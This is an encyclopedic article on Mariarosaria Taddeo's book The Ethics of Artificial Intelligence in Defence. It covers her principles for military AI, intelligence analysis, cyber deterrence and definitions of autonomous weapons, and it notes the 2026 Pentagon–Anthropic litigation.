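# Mariarosaria Taddeo's The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Defence

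## The book's framework and its principles for defence AI

*The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* is a book by Mariarosaria Taddeo about what armed forces in liberal democracies may and may not do with artificial intelligence. Oxford University Press published it online in December 2024 and in hardback in January 2025. The book combines AI ethics, which has mostly dealt with civilian uses, with just war theory, the ethical tradition on when and how states may fight. Taddeo examines intelligence analysis, cyber operations and autonomous weapons, and concludes that autonomous weapons meant to kill are impermissible.

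Taddeo is Professor of Digital Ethics and Defence Technologies at the Oxford Internet Institute. According to the notice for her lecture *The ethics of artificial intelligence in national defence*, she also holds an ethics fellowship at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research. The fellowship belongs to the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the research arm of the UK Ministry of Defence, and she sits on the ministry's AI ethics panel. She therefore writes about a ministry that she advises and that has funded some of her research. The papers it funded carry a disclaimer that their contents are not ministry policy, and she criticises official principles bluntly.

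The book gathers about sixteen years of work. In the Oxford Internet Institute podcast episode *How Can AI Be Deployed Ethically in the Defence Sector?*, Taddeo recalled defence officials worrying that cyber and procurement staff would each do ethics in their own way, or that only some of them would do it at all. She offers a single framework instead, and the eight chapters follow its order. Chapter 1 lays the groundwork and chapter 2 sets out ethical principles. Chapters 3 to 5 cover intelligence analysis, the ethics of cyber operations, and cyber deterrence. The last three chapters cover how to define autonomous weapon systems, who can accept moral responsibility for what they do, and whether just war theory permits them. Much of this material began as journal papers, many of them co-authored.

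### Just war theory

In Taddeo and Sutcliffe's interview *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2025), Taddeo traces the just war tradition to Cicero and Thomas Aquinas. *Jus ad bellum* governs the decision to go to war, including whether the cause is just and whether the war's harm will be proportionate to the wrong it is meant to right. *Jus in bello* governs conduct during the fighting, and *jus post bellum* covers the aftermath. Taddeo's arguments rely mostly on three rules of conduct. Distinction requires combatants to spare non-combatants. Necessity allows only the force that a legitimate military aim requires. Proportionality forbids harm that is excessive relative to that aim.

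A commander who shells an ammunition depot beside a row of houses may satisfy all three rules if the depot matters enough and she takes care to limit harm to the houses. This reasoning is known as the doctrine of double effect, which says that an attacker may cause harm to non-combatants that she foresees but does not intend. Taddeo, McNeish and colleagues (2021) stress in *Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence in National Defence* that this permission is narrow, because proportionality, necessity and a duty of care all limit it.

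The same principles underlie the Geneva Conventions and the rest of international humanitarian law. Taddeo thinks they remain valid for AI but are hard to apply. Her main example is assigning blame. The Nuremberg tribunal held that crimes against international law "are committed by men, not by abstract entities", and that the law can be enforced only by punishing individuals. Taddeo argues that when a learning system does something neither its designer nor its user intended, there is no intention on which to base moral responsibility. She limits her theory to states fighting other states or terrorists. A government's use of AI against protesters or migrants raises human rights questions, which she thinks need a different analysis.

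### One technology, three uses

"AI in defence" covers everything from back-office software to weapons that choose their own targets, so anyone analysing it has to decide what to look at. Taddeo uses the *level of abstraction*, a tool that the philosopher Luciano Floridi adapted from computer science. A level of abstraction is a set of observable features, chosen to suit the purpose of the analysis, along with a statement of what they represent. Taddeo, Blanchard and Thomas (2024) illustrate the idea with a car in *From AI Ethics Principles to Practices*. An engineer who wants to reduce drag looks at the car's shape, weight and materials, while a buyer who cares about appearance looks at its colour. Neither view ranks above the other.

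For defence, the 2021 paper combines two levels. The observables at the first level are the purposes for which an institution deploys AI. At the second, they are the aspects of design, development and deployment that may have unethical consequences for each purpose. The paper leaves aside how a system works internally and what function its engineers intended. AI is easy to repurpose, so its original function is a poor guide to its effects. Military purposes are easy to identify and likely to last, whereas a full catalogue of current applications would soon be out of date. The book keeps this reasoning, judging by a passage quoted in Iraj Abid's Modern Diplomacy review, also titled *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Defence*.

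Taddeo divides the uses of AI in defence into three categories. *Sustainment and support* covers back-office work, logistics, intelligence and the protection of a force's own networks. *Adversarial and non-kinetic* uses act against an opponent without physical force, as most cyber operations do. *Adversarial and kinetic* uses bring AI into combat, whether in software that helps soldiers identify targets or in fully autonomous weapons.

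An invented example, not one of Taddeo's, shows why purpose matters more than function. Suppose an army buys a program that classifies objects in photographs. A quartermaster uses it to count crates in a warehouse, where a mistake means a wrong order. An intelligence unit uses the same program on street cameras to pick out people of interest. Mistakes there fall on individuals, and even correct results intrude on their privacy. If someone mounts the program on an armed drone to recognise enemy vehicles, an error can kill a family in a van, even if its error rate is unchanged. Taddeo's scheme classes both the crate-counting and the surveillance as support, so one category can include uses with very different stakes. The scheme is deliberately only moderately detailed, and it does not separate submarines from aircraft either.

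Risk rises from support to kinetic uses because the ethical requirements accumulate. A logistics tool must be transparent and preserve human autonomy. An offensive cyber tool must also stay under meaningful control and avoid escalation. A weapon must meet all of these requirements and respect the dignity of the people it targets.

### The predictability problem

When the podcast's presenter asked which risk most needed attention, Sir Chris Deverell, a retired four-star general who now advises defence start-ups, began with the predictability problem. Taddeo agreed that it was "the core question". *Artificial Intelligence for National Security* (Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues, 2022) defines predictability as the degree to which one can say what an AI system will do. The problem concerns correct outputs as much as errors, because a system can work as it should and still do something that nobody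 could have foreseen when it entered service. Deverell's example was move 37, which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol and which no human would have found. Taddeo gave examples of errors, including a Twitter chatbot that learned to repeat Nazi language and the falsehoods that language models make up.

Some of the causes are technical. Engineers train a learning system on examples instead of writing its rules, so an inspector cannot look up how it tells a tank from a tractor. Different firms may supply the data, the model and the training, and the 2022 report concludes that nobody can account for every source of error in such a process. Slight changes to an input can also degrade a model's output disproportionately. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the US advocacy group ARI, adds that performance degrades unpredictably and without warning outside the range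 of the training data.

Abid's summary of the book lists other causes that lie in the setting of use: the operational context, the pairing of people with machines, the curation of data, and "technical debt", the accumulated shortcuts in older software that later work has to build on. An operator who trusts the machine too readily, or overrides it at the wrong moment, changes what the whole team does, and inspecting the software would not reveal this.

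More testing helps but cannot close the gap. A greyscale picture of only 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 possible shades for each pixel, can take 256^10,000 different forms, a number more than 24,000 digits long. Most of those pictures are noise, but there are still far too many meaningful ones to test. Testers can therefore try only a sample, and good results are reassuring only if the model handles untested inputs as it handles the tested ones. That cannot be assumed of a model that fails on slightly altered inputs. A model that keeps learning in the field also soon differs from the version that passed the test. These problems are worse in war because an opponent will look for inputs that the testers missed.

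Taddeo concludes that control over AI is never complete, because nobody can fully control what they cannot fully predict. She has nonetheless called it reckless for armies to discard the technology in the present international situation. The 2022 report proposes a standard from safety engineering, which is to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practical and to tolerate less of it the more a decision matters.

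Deverell is more optimistic. He thinks better tools for interpreting and testing models are making the problem easier, although more powerful models make it harder. He imagined a weapon with a 99% chance each of identifying its target correctly, selecting the right munition and striking lawfully, and asked why an army should not use it if it outperforms people. If the failures are independent, the weapon would get all three right about 97% of the time, leaving about three bad engagements in every hundred. That might still be better than a human crew. But a success rate from trials holds only in similar conditions, and the predictability problem casts doubt on whether the battlefield will resemble the trials.

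### Five principles

The 2021 paper behind the book's second chapter proposes five principles for institutions that use AI in defence: they must justify each use and be able to override it; make their systems, and the processes around them, just and transparent; keep moral responsibility with people; maintain meaningful human control; and ensure that the systems are reliable. Two of the paper's four authors worked at Dstl. The paper applies the principles only to support and non-kinetic uses and leaves weapons to later research, whereas the book extends its framework to weapons. This list comes from the paper, though several of the same commitments appear in Abid's account of the book.

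The principle of justified and overridable uses requires an institution to give reasons both for adopting AI and for declining it, since forgoing a useful system also has disadvantages. For a logistics tool, this means weighing faster decisions against risks such as the loss of human expertise. For a cyber attack, it means showing that the system will respect necessity, distinction and proportionality. This is difficult when the attack damages data or services, because the rules were developed around physical harm. Somebody must also be able to reverse the decision in time. Abid finds the same caution in the book, where Taddeo writes that AI is "not fit for every task" and wants its use in intelligence analysis to remain overridable.

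Justice, under the second heading, means that a system must not discriminate unduly or lead to breaches of just war theory. For transparency, the system should be explainable and the process around it traceable, with a record of who supplied the model, the data and the training. Taddeo and colleagues want audits to cover people as well as machines. They also want independent scrutiny of suppliers. This scrutiny may stay secret for security reasons, as long as those who carry it out answer to the public for their assessment.

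The principle of human moral responsibility rests on the idea that an AI system can act in ways that matter morally, but only people can bear responsibility for what it does. The book offers two ways of assigning that responsibility. A "linear" approach follows the chain of command and holds whoever decided to use the system responsible for its failures and unexpected behaviour, provided they had the training and information to understand the risk. A "radial" approach covers unintended harm caused by a combination of innocent actions. It holds every agent in the network fully responsible regardless of intent, much as strict liability does in law.

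Floridi developed the radial idea to make everyone in a network more careful, not to distribute punishment. But Taddeo's appeal to Nuremberg was about punishing individuals. The basis for that has to come from the linear approach, which depends on commanders understanding systems that are hard to predict. Taddeo returns to this problem for weapons in chapter 7.

Meaningful human control requires, at a minimum, that a person who understands the system watches over it and can unplug it in time. In its most demanding form, the people in charge combine technical, legal and ethical training, so that letting the system run is a considered decision and more than a formality. Both forms exclude "fire and forget" uses, though what control should mean for weapons in particular is a separate dispute. The last principle, reliability, calls for monitoring throughout a system's service life as well as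 tests before deployment. The paper suggests training models against deliberate attacks and comparing a fielded system's output with that of a baseline copy kept in simulation. It adds that monitoring must not take too much time or computing power, a limit that will be hardest to meet in fast operations.

### From procurement to retirement

Principles may change nothing by themselves. The 2024 paper on method cites a survey in which software students and professional developers responded to ethical scenarios. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the answers of those who had first seen a code of ethics and those who had not. Defence institutions have tried to be more practical, but Blanchard, Thomas and Taddeo (2024), in *Ethical governance of artificial intelligence for defence*, find that American and Australian guidance leaves the hardest choices open. On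 a US worksheet, for example, project staff state whether they have clearly defined their tasks, but the worksheet gives no criterion for a good answer. Engineers and managers then have to make moral decisions that they may lack the expertise to make.

Taddeo and colleagues would give those decisions to an independent ethics board. Its members would include specialists in AI, law and military ethics, along with representatives of the defence institution, technology suppliers, civil society and bodies such as the Red Cross. They would follow the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's rules for fair discussion, under which each party argues its case, considers the others' interests, and looks for norms whose effects all can accept as fair. The board would first decide how many stages to divide a system's life cycle into, and the paper suggests six.

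| Stage | Who answers for it | Example of an ethical risk |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement | The defence user | A solution out of proportion to the problem |
| Design | User and provider | Excessive collection of data |
| Development | User and provider | Data gathered without proper consent |
| Evaluation | User and provider | Vague specifications for deployment |
| Operation | The defence user | Improper use with unforeseen outcomes |
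| Retirement | The defence user | Missing logs |

Next the board turns each principle into requirements for each stage, using a method Taddeo and colleagues borrow from judges who interpret constitutions. The board asks what value a principle protects, then chooses the reading that protects it in practice. Under the principle of justified and overridable uses, for example, a project might stay in procurement until it had a map of the ethical risks with plans to reduce them, an analysis showing that the military value justifies any breach of rights, and a procedure for people to override the system.

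Principles can conflict, as when the choice is between a robust but opaque system and a transparent but brittle one. No fixed ranking settles such cases, so the board would state when one principle takes priority and when the order reverses. This depends on how likely a harm is and how bad it would be in the system's intended use. For example, if a supplier will not disclose how it built its model, there is a risk that nobody can say who is responsible for a failure. That risk is the same for a stores program and a weapon, but the consequences are far worse for the weapon, so the board should tolerate much less secrecy there.

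Abid's review confirms that the book adopts this life-cycle approach, which remains a proposal. The requirements in the paper are hypothetical, since no such board has drawn them up, and the authors leave enforcement to the institutions themselves. They admit that without institutional support the method would be no more useful than the principles alone. It is also hard to see how a ministry, its contractors and outside critics could openly discuss a secret system.

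### The official principles and the use of force

The US Department of Defense adopted five principles in 2020. According to GovTech Review's *US DOD adopts ethical principles for AI*, military AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. NATO adopted its own set in 2021. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious Safe and Responsible* (2022) lists five principles: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability.

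Taddeo objects that such principles could apply to a bank, a hospital or a school, and that they avoid the one thing that sets defence apart, the state's use of force. On the podcast, Deverell agreed that the wording is this general, but he thought the principles were sound and that the difficulty lay in the detail of applying them. Taddeo accepted that they were "sound" but maintained that they were "insufficient", because the drafters could have dealt openly with justice in war.

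Her best evidence comes from the Defense Innovation Board, the advisory body that drafted the American list. In a supporting document, the board explained that it had avoided the word "fairness" because of a departmental mantra that fights should not be fair. Deverell interpreted this as American commanders' cultural habit of wanting to be certain of winning before they put soldiers in harm's way. Taddeo replied that just war theory allows an army to seek an advantage, but not to use whatever means it likes to win. The 2021 paper objects more specifically that the American list calls for "appropriate" human judgement without saying what is appropriate, asks for systems that people can switch off but sets no minimum of control, and does nothing to protect a soldier's ability to dissent from a machine's recommendation.

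The complaint is weaker against the British text. Its full statement of human-centricity, which Taddeo and colleagues quote in their 2024 paper, includes the phrases "targets of military action" and "taking account of military necessity", which no hospital would use. But this mention of necessity gives an officer no guidance on how to judge it when a machine proposes the target, so Deverell's point about detail and Taddeo's about justice in war are closer than their exchange suggests.

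By 2026 the argument in Washington had moved to whether anything beyond the law should restrict military AI. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of a court opinion, describes how the dispute unfolded. In January Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, ordered that AI contracts include "any lawful use" language. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, barred their use for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February Hegseth gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused on 26 February. In March Hegseth declared its products a supply chain risk, and the Pentagon ordered their removal.

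The demand conflicts directly with Taddeo's approach, since she and her co-authors offer their principles as guidance on what to do once a system complies with the law. Both parties also appealed to reliability. Defense News's *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company said AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, while the court took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation.

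The courts have split. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down a parallel designation as unlawful retaliation, as Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*. On 25 September the appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. That request was still open on 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court was likely to grant it.

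## AI without physical force: intelligence analysis and cyber operations

The book's third chapter is about intelligence work, which includes mass surveillance, one of the two uses that Anthropic refused the Pentagon. Blanchard and Taddeo (2023) discuss much of the same material in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence for Intelligence Analysis*. They reviewed 131 texts, most of them about American agencies. Little had been written about AI in analysis itself, so they also drew on studies of data collection and predictive policing. The agencies' secrecy limited them to public information.

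Intelligence agencies collect far more data than people can examine. The director of the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which studies satellite pictures, once estimated that examining the next twenty years of imagery by hand would take eight million analysts. Researchers at the University of Missouri trained a neural network to look for missile sites across 35,000 square miles of south-eastern China. It matched the 90% accuracy of human analysts and worked eighty times faster. Other programs translate documents, transcribe calls, match faces or pick out the items an analyst should look at first.

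Some agencies also hope that a model can identify terrorists before they attack. In 2023 Blanchard and Taddeo knew of no model that had identified an individual in this way. Attacks are rare, so there are few past cases to learn from, and terrorists fit no consistent profile. Because attackers are so rare, even a very accurate model would flag mostly innocent people. Suppose 100 people in a country of ten million are planning attacks, and a program flags 99% of them while wrongly flagging only 1% of everyone else. It would flag 99 plotters and 99,999 innocent people, so about one flag in a thousand would be right. In 2015 a start-up called PredictifyMe claimed to predict suicide attacks with 72% accuracy, and the United Nations partnered with it to help protect schools in Pakistan. Nobody could verify the figure, and the company soon collapsed.

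### Intrusion, opacity, bias and authoritarian drift

Abid's Modern Diplomacy review lists four concerns in the book's chapter, starting with intrusion. Whether AI makes surveillance more or less intrusive depends on when intrusion begins. David Omand and Mark Phythian, who write on the ethics of spying, argue that if a computer intercepts, stores and filters out a message that no analyst ever sees, the intrusion is only potential and does the individual negligible harm. On that view, a good filter protects privacy. David Anderson, a former independent reviewer of Britain's terrorism laws, held that in law the state interferes with a message as soon as it collects, stores or filters it, even if no human is involved.

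Blanchard and Taddeo are closer to Anderson. They point out that mass collection can harm groups and institutions as well as individuals, including people who never learn of it. They also warn of "data creep". Models need a lot of data to work well, so an agency that adopts them has a reason to collect more.

Intrusion may still be justified. The UK Supreme Court asks whether the aim is important enough, whether the measure is rationally connected to it, whether something less intrusive would do, and whether the result is fair to both the individual and the community. Kathleen McKendrick of the think tank Chatham House argues that predictive analytics fails this test, because most of the data would come from people of no interest to the agency. Blanchard and Taddeo propose a safeguard instead of a ban. An agency should decide which data are relevant to a purpose before it collects any, and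 should take the less intrusive kind where two would serve equally well. Applied strictly, this rule would exclude a great deal of data, because a model that looks for unusual behaviour needs data about ordinary behaviour, and its operators often cannot say in advance which details will matter.

The second concern is opacity. Analysts must be able to defend an assessment to powerful people who disagree with it, which is hard when a neural network produced it by steps nobody can follow. Blanchard and Taddeo recommend interpretable models. They cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who found that simple models often perform about as well as complex ones when the data are structured and have meaningful features. This is true of a table of bank transfers but generally not of satellite pictures or intercepted calls, and the program that found the missile sites was a deep neural network. For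 such data, more depends on their other safeguard, regular audits of the software, the decisions it feeds into and the organisation that uses it. They would adapt an existing 40-item protocol that names the person best placed to confirm each item.

Blanchard and Taddeo's main example of bias is EMBERS, a forecasting program funded with American intelligence research money. It used news and social media to predict unrest, election results and disease outbreaks. It judged the mood of a text using a list of English words that American college students had scored for emotion in the 1990s, and its operators applied the list to Latin America. "Graduate" and "diploma" had some of the highest scores. Words relating to women were mostly pejorative, while those relating to men were mostly positive. Heather Roff, who examined the program, concluded that its developers had never considered whether the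 list suited their purpose. Blanchard and Taddeo want analysts to have access to the data behind a model and the skill to check how it treats protected characteristics such as sex or ethnicity. They also recommend having diverse teams check models and running the models on synthetic data.

The last concern is drift towards authoritarian use. Many repressive governments can already gather data on their citizens but cannot afford the staff to make sense of it, and AI removes that limit. The Chinese company Huawei has filed a patent that covers recognising Uighurs, a mostly Muslim minority, in the street. Democracies face a milder form of the problem, since it is doubtful that the public has consented to an agency's decisions if the agency cannot explain how AI affects them. Blanchard and Taddeo propose that an independent body check the case for each use. Its assessments would stay confidential,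 but the public would know who sat on it, and it would share accountability with the agency for misuse. Sharing accountability would give the body a reason to be strict before it approves a system, but also a reason to keep quiet about problems afterwards.

The 2023 review includes a fifth problem, the difficulty of sharing intelligence through AI platforms, which Abid does not list among the book's concerns. Blanchard and Taddeo call it more cultural than ethical. In one American agency, a pilot AI program generated leads for investigators, but they had little time and followed up their own leads first.

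### Why rules for physical force fit badly

Cyber operations go further than analysis because they act on an opponent's systems. "Just Information Warfare", a paper in the philosophy journal *Topoi*, sets out Taddeo's theory of when such operations are just. Taddeo (2014) makes the same case in *Information Warfare and Just War Theory* by testing three just war rules on attacks that need not hurt anyone.

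War must be a last resort. Two states might be close to war, and one could end the crisis without casualties by disabling the other's networks. If the cyber attack is an act of war, the rule forbids it as a first strike, and the state may have to fight a bloody war later. War must also do more good than harm. If harm means deaths and physical damage, almost any bloodless cyber attack meets this condition, including one that wipes a database of irreplaceable historical records. Finally, soldiers may not attack non-combatants. But a civilian can take part in a cyber attack from home and go on with ordinary life, so neither a uniform nor presence on a battlefield shows who is fighting.

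Taddeo keeps the rules of just war theory but objects to what they cover. They protect people but offer little guidance on databases or software, which most cyber attacks target for damage. To fill the gap, she uses Floridi's information ethics. Floridi calls the environment of information and everything in it the infosphere. It includes people and buildings as well as files, because he describes them all as informational entities. In his view, each has a minimal right to exist and flourish, which other claims can override. He calls their destruction or corruption "entropy" (the word has a different meaning in physics), and he holds that moral agents have a duty not to cause it, to prevent it and to remove it.

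From this Taddeo derives three principles for information warfare:

1. A state may wage it only against entities that endanger or disrupt the well-being of the infosphere.
2. A state may wage it to preserve that well-being.
3. A state may not wage it to promote that well-being.

Taddeo compares the permitted role to that of the police, who act against crimes but do not try to improve a city's architecture or its laws. The principles allow an early cyber attack that averts a conventional war, since the war would destroy more. Wiping historical records also counts as a harm under these principles. According to Abid, the book presents principles for "just non-kinetic cyberwarfare" and aims to discourage attacks that make the infosphere less stable.

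Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, shows how the principles would apply to a real operation, although it is a mixed case because it was a cyber operation that physically damaged machinery. Its makers designed it to target a specific configuration of Siemens software used to control Iranian nuclear centrifuges. Under the first principle, the centrifuges were a legitimate target only if they endangered the infosphere. They would meet that condition if the nuclear programme was going to produce a bomb, but not if it fuelled power stations. The second principle would permit an attack meant to prevent damage to the infosphere, and the third would rule out one meant to give Iran a better government.

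The next question is proportionality. Stuxnet escaped onto the internet and infected systems in Azerbaijan, Indonesia, India, Pakistan and the United States. Taddeo counts those infections, which a casualty count would leave out, because she considers corrupting a computer system a harm in itself. Under her theory, Stuxnet's makers therefore have more harm to justify. But the theory doesn't settle what Iran intended, which is the most important question, and neither would a traditional argument about preventive war.

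### Sleat's objection

In "Just cyber war?" (*Review of International Studies*), the political theorist Matt Sleat argues that an ethics centred on the infosphere neglects harm to people. When an attacker deletes a hospital's records, the victims are the patients whose treatment depends on them. If the attack is wrong because it harms those patients, just war theory needs a fuller account of how the loss of data hurts people, but it does not need to give data rights.

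Taddeo already gives part of a reply in her 2014 chapter. She stresses that giving every entity a minimal right does not make all entities equally valuable, and that a file's right is overridden whenever it conflicts with that of something more valuable. A commander who had to choose between a patient and a server would therefore choose the patient. Taddeo also calls the informational view a starting point that other moral views can enrich.

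This answers the charge that her theory puts software on a par with people, but not Sleat's more basic objection. In the same chapter, Taddeo bases an entity's value on what it can contribute to the flourishing of the infosphere, and makes respect for the infosphere's rights "the most fundamental requirement" of a just information war. On this view, people come first only because they contribute more. Most readers would say instead that the infosphere matters because of the people in it. Her example of the historical records doesn't settle the issue either, since people value their history and lose something when its records disappear.

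Taddeo's theory also replaces the distinction between soldiers and civilians with one between licit and illicit targets. Any entity that increases entropy, military or civilian, becomes a licit target. That rule may be tolerable if the attack only disables a hacker's laptop, but it would be alarming if applied to missiles. In her 2025 interview with Sutcliffe, Taddeo is more cautious, saying that defence, deterrence and attack must all respect distinction and proportionality. She asks whether Ukrainians who report Russian troop movements through an app lose their protection, and whether technology companies that become defence contractors are legitimate targets, but she leaves both questions open.

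A state that sees itself as the police of the infosphere may also overreach. *Information Warfare*, a short response to an earlier paper by Taddeo, questions the habit of calling digital environments a military "domain", because the term invites the pursuit of "dominion".

### Deterrence without knowing the attacker

Chapter 5 covers how a state can discourage cyber attacks. *Deterrence and Norms to Foster Stability in Cyberspace* (Taddeo, 2018) defines classical deterrence as working by conditional threats. The defender must know who is planning to attack and convey a credible threat. The punishment must be proportionate to the damage, yet severe enough to outweigh what the attacker would gain.

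In *How to Deter in Cyberspace*, Taddeo (2018) argues that a defender online cannot reliably meet any of these conditions. Attackers route operations through computers in other countries and build their tools from other people's code, so even tracing an attack to a country does not prove who ordered it. Threats are less credible because they depend on the defender's reputation, and states hide the attacks they failed to stop. A proportionate response is also hard to determine when the damage is not physical.

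Attribution matters so much because the expected punishment depends on the chance of identifying the attacker. Suppose the attacker gains 10 and the heaviest proportionate punishment is 12. If punishment is certain, the attacker loses more than it gains. If the defender has only an even chance of identifying the attacker, the expected punishment falls to 6, which is less than the gain. To deter the attack at those odds, the defender would have to threaten a punishment of more than 20, which proportionality forbids.

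Taddeo also does not think that good defences will deter attackers, because every system has flaws and finding one takes only time, means and determination. In her alternative, once an attack is under way, the defender identifies the machines it comes from, whoever controls them, and strikes back at them. This shows the opponent the harm it would suffer if it attacked again. Retaliation does not prevent the first attack, but it may make the same opponent hesitate before the next, and over time it earns the defender a reputation that makes its threats believable. Abid reports the same three elements in the book: target identification, retaliation and demonstrative action.

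The model avoids the attribution problem only when the attacking machine belongs to the attacker. If the attacker has hijacked a university server, a counter-attack punishes the university, while the attacker moves to another server and learns little. The principles of distinction and proportionality would rule out many such counter-attacks. To apply them, the defender has to find out who owns the machine and what else it does, which takes some of the time the model was supposed to save.

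It would also be hard to know whether the model worked. *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence* points out that successful deterrence results in an absence of attacks, which is difficult to measure. An opponent who stops attacking after a counter-attack may be afraid or may be preparing a better attack.

### What AI adds and where escalation could start

In 2016 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a contest called the Cyber Grand Challenge. Seven AI systems found and patched their own flaws while finding and exploiting flaws in the others. Two years later Taddeo wrote that defensive AI could already identify an attacking system and retaliate against it.

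The main gain in identification is speed, but speed also leaves less time to notice a mistake, and a counter-attack on the wrong country's network could start a conflict between states that had no quarrel. Taddeo worries more about retaliation. A system that learns from each exchange may counter-attack more aggressively each time, until its response is disproportionate and someone answers with physical force. Demonstration is also risky when both sides have automated their defences. If one side's system sends what its operators mean as a warning and the other side's system registers a new attack, the two can keep attacking each other before any official has looked at the logs. A counter-attack may also give the opponent its code, and Taddeo stresses that cyber weapons are much easier to copy and reuse than other weapons.

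Taddeo accepts that her model cannot keep cyberspace stable without enforceable international norms. She proposes that states agree on which targets are off limits and what counts as a proportionate response. Allies would test their defensive AI against one another's and tell each other about fatal flaws in key systems. The UN Security Council would investigate suspected state attacks, establish who was behind them and punish breaches. Russia, which she names as a suspected attacker of American power and water systems, has a veto there. A UN expert group had already failed in 2017 to produce recommendations on how states should behave. The proposal also requires attribution, which she designed her deterrence model to avoid, because the Council cannot punish a state without identifying it.

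### Contesting opponents continuously

Taddeo takes her account of cyberspace from earlier work by Richard Harknett and Emily Goldman, who describe an environment of persistent offence in which a defender who keeps adjusting can win in the short term but never strategically. Michael Fischerkeller and Harknett start from nearly the same premise as Taddeo and conclude that states should stop relying on deterrence. They argue that a state should operate continuously against its opponents to limit what they can do, rather than wait to respond to a particular attack.

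Taddeo's retaliation is narrower, because it answers an attack and aims to prevent the next one. Her police analogy also counts against permanent operations in other states' networks, since police need a crime or the near prospect of one. In practice the difference may be small, because a state that is attacked every day and answers each attack is also fighting continuously, though it can still stop when the attacks do. *Beyond Punishment* warns that doubts about cyber deterrence have become a justification for pre-emptive or continuous action, since striking first starts to look responsible if deterrence does not work. The warning applies most directly to Fischerkeller and Harknett. But Taddeo also argues that more retaliation is needed because classical deterrence fails, and only her norms and the just war rules limit that retaliation.

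### Speed and the attacker's advantage

Taddeo argues that attackers in cyberspace have a tactical and strategic advantage over defenders, and that AI will speed up attacks and make them harder to control. But the systems in the Cyber Grand Challenge repaired flaws as well as exploiting them, so AI can speed up defence too. A hypothetical case shows what the balance between attack and defence depends on. Suppose researchers use AI to audit software that millions of websites run, and find a critical flaw. They report it privately, and the maintainers prepare a fix.

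If the fix comes out before any attacker knows of the flaw, AI has helped the defenders, and one fix protects every site that installs it. This would count against Taddeo's claim that attacking is tactically more advantageous, but it would not refute the strategic claim, which is compatible with defenders winning in the short term if they keep up.

If word of the flaw leaks early, the attacker gains the advantage, because an attacker with AI needs only one working method, while the owners of millions of sites each have to install the fix. Even if the fix is released promptly, sites that are slow to update stay exposed, and a spy could quietly use the flaw against a few chosen targets. But if AI audits regularly found serious flaws before attackers did, and owners installed the fixes quickly, Taddeo's case for leaving defence out of deterrence would be much harder to sustain.

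## Autonomous weapons: definition, human control and responsibility

Chapter 6 of the book discusses what makes a weapon autonomous. The definition matters in practice because a government can promise never to build autonomous weapons and then define them so narrowly that the promise rules out almost nothing. In *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Taddeo and Blanchard (2022) collected 12 official definitions from states and from organisations such as NATO and the Red Cross, then wrote their own.

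### What makes a weapon autonomous

By their definition, an autonomous weapon can change its own internal states to pursue a goal without another agent directly intervening. An internal state is the system's configuration at a given moment, such as the values in a neural network, and changing it changes how the system behaves. A drone changes its own state when it finds nothing in one field and starts searching the next. A landmine doesn't qualify, because it has no goal and explodes only when something sets it off.

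The weapon may also be able to learn, which means changing the transition rules that govern how it moves from one state to another. Learning is optional, so weapons with fixed rules can be autonomous too. The lower boundary is therefore less clear than Taddeo and Blanchard suggest, because one of their examples of a fixed-rule weapon, a sensor that detects an incoming object and fires at it, is not obviously different from a landmine. They still criticise the American and Red Cross definitions for omitting learning, because learning makes newer weapons much harder to predict.

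The next clause requires that people deploy the weapon to exert physical force on an object or a person, which excludes cyber weapons. The weapon must also be able to "identify, select or attack" the target without another agent's help. A later paper by Taddeo and Blanchard repeats the definition with "and" instead of "or". This affects a great many drones. If an operator picks out a truck and the drone then homes in on it unaided, the drone is autonomous under "or" but not under "and". According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times report, this kind of homing was until recently the only large-scale use of machine vision in the war in Ukraine.

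The official definitions of autonomous weapons differ on whether they cover a drone that searches an area, picks out an armoured vehicle and attacks it while an operator watches and can call off the attack.

| Definition | Main requirement | Is the drone autonomous? |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2012 | Selects and engages targets without further human input, even if a person can override it | Yes |
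| United Kingdom, 2018 | Understands "higher-level intent and direction" | No |
| France, 2016 | Has no link at all to the chain of command | No |
| China, 2018 | Is lethal, free of human control throughout, impossible to stop, indiscriminate and able to learn beyond what people expect | No |
| Taddeo and Blanchard | Pursues a goal and finds, chooses or attacks targets unaided, with or without human control | Yes |

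China's definition covers only weapons that cannot be stopped and that kill regardless of the target. Few commanders would want such a weapon, and the rule of distinction already forbids indiscriminate attacks. China can therefore support a ban on using autonomous weapons, as it has, without giving up much that its army would want. In 2011, its army used a much broader definition, which covered any weapon that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy targets automatically.

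The British definition, which requires a system to understand higher-level intent, has a similar effect. Air University's *So Just What Is a Killer Robot* traces the phrase about intent to at least 2011. In 2022 Taddeo and Blanchard thought that AI systems had no such understanding and were very unlikely to acquire it. Language models that act on loosely worded instructions have since made this less certain, but people would still disagree about whether such a model really understands its commander.

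On the Oxford Internet Institute podcast, Taddeo hesitantly attributed to China a definition that requires machines to understand the user's intention. That wording resembles British doctrine, and the Chinese text of 2018, as Taddeo and Blanchard quote it, doesn't mention intention. Deverell concluded from Taddeo's remark that China was probably developing weapons that fell just short of the definition. This may still be right, since the Chinese text leaves plenty of room for such weapons, but the same suspicion would apply to Britain. Taddeo added that Britain had changed its definition after a debate in the House of Lords. In their paper, she and Blanchard note that Britain adopted NATO's broader wording without withdrawing its own definition.

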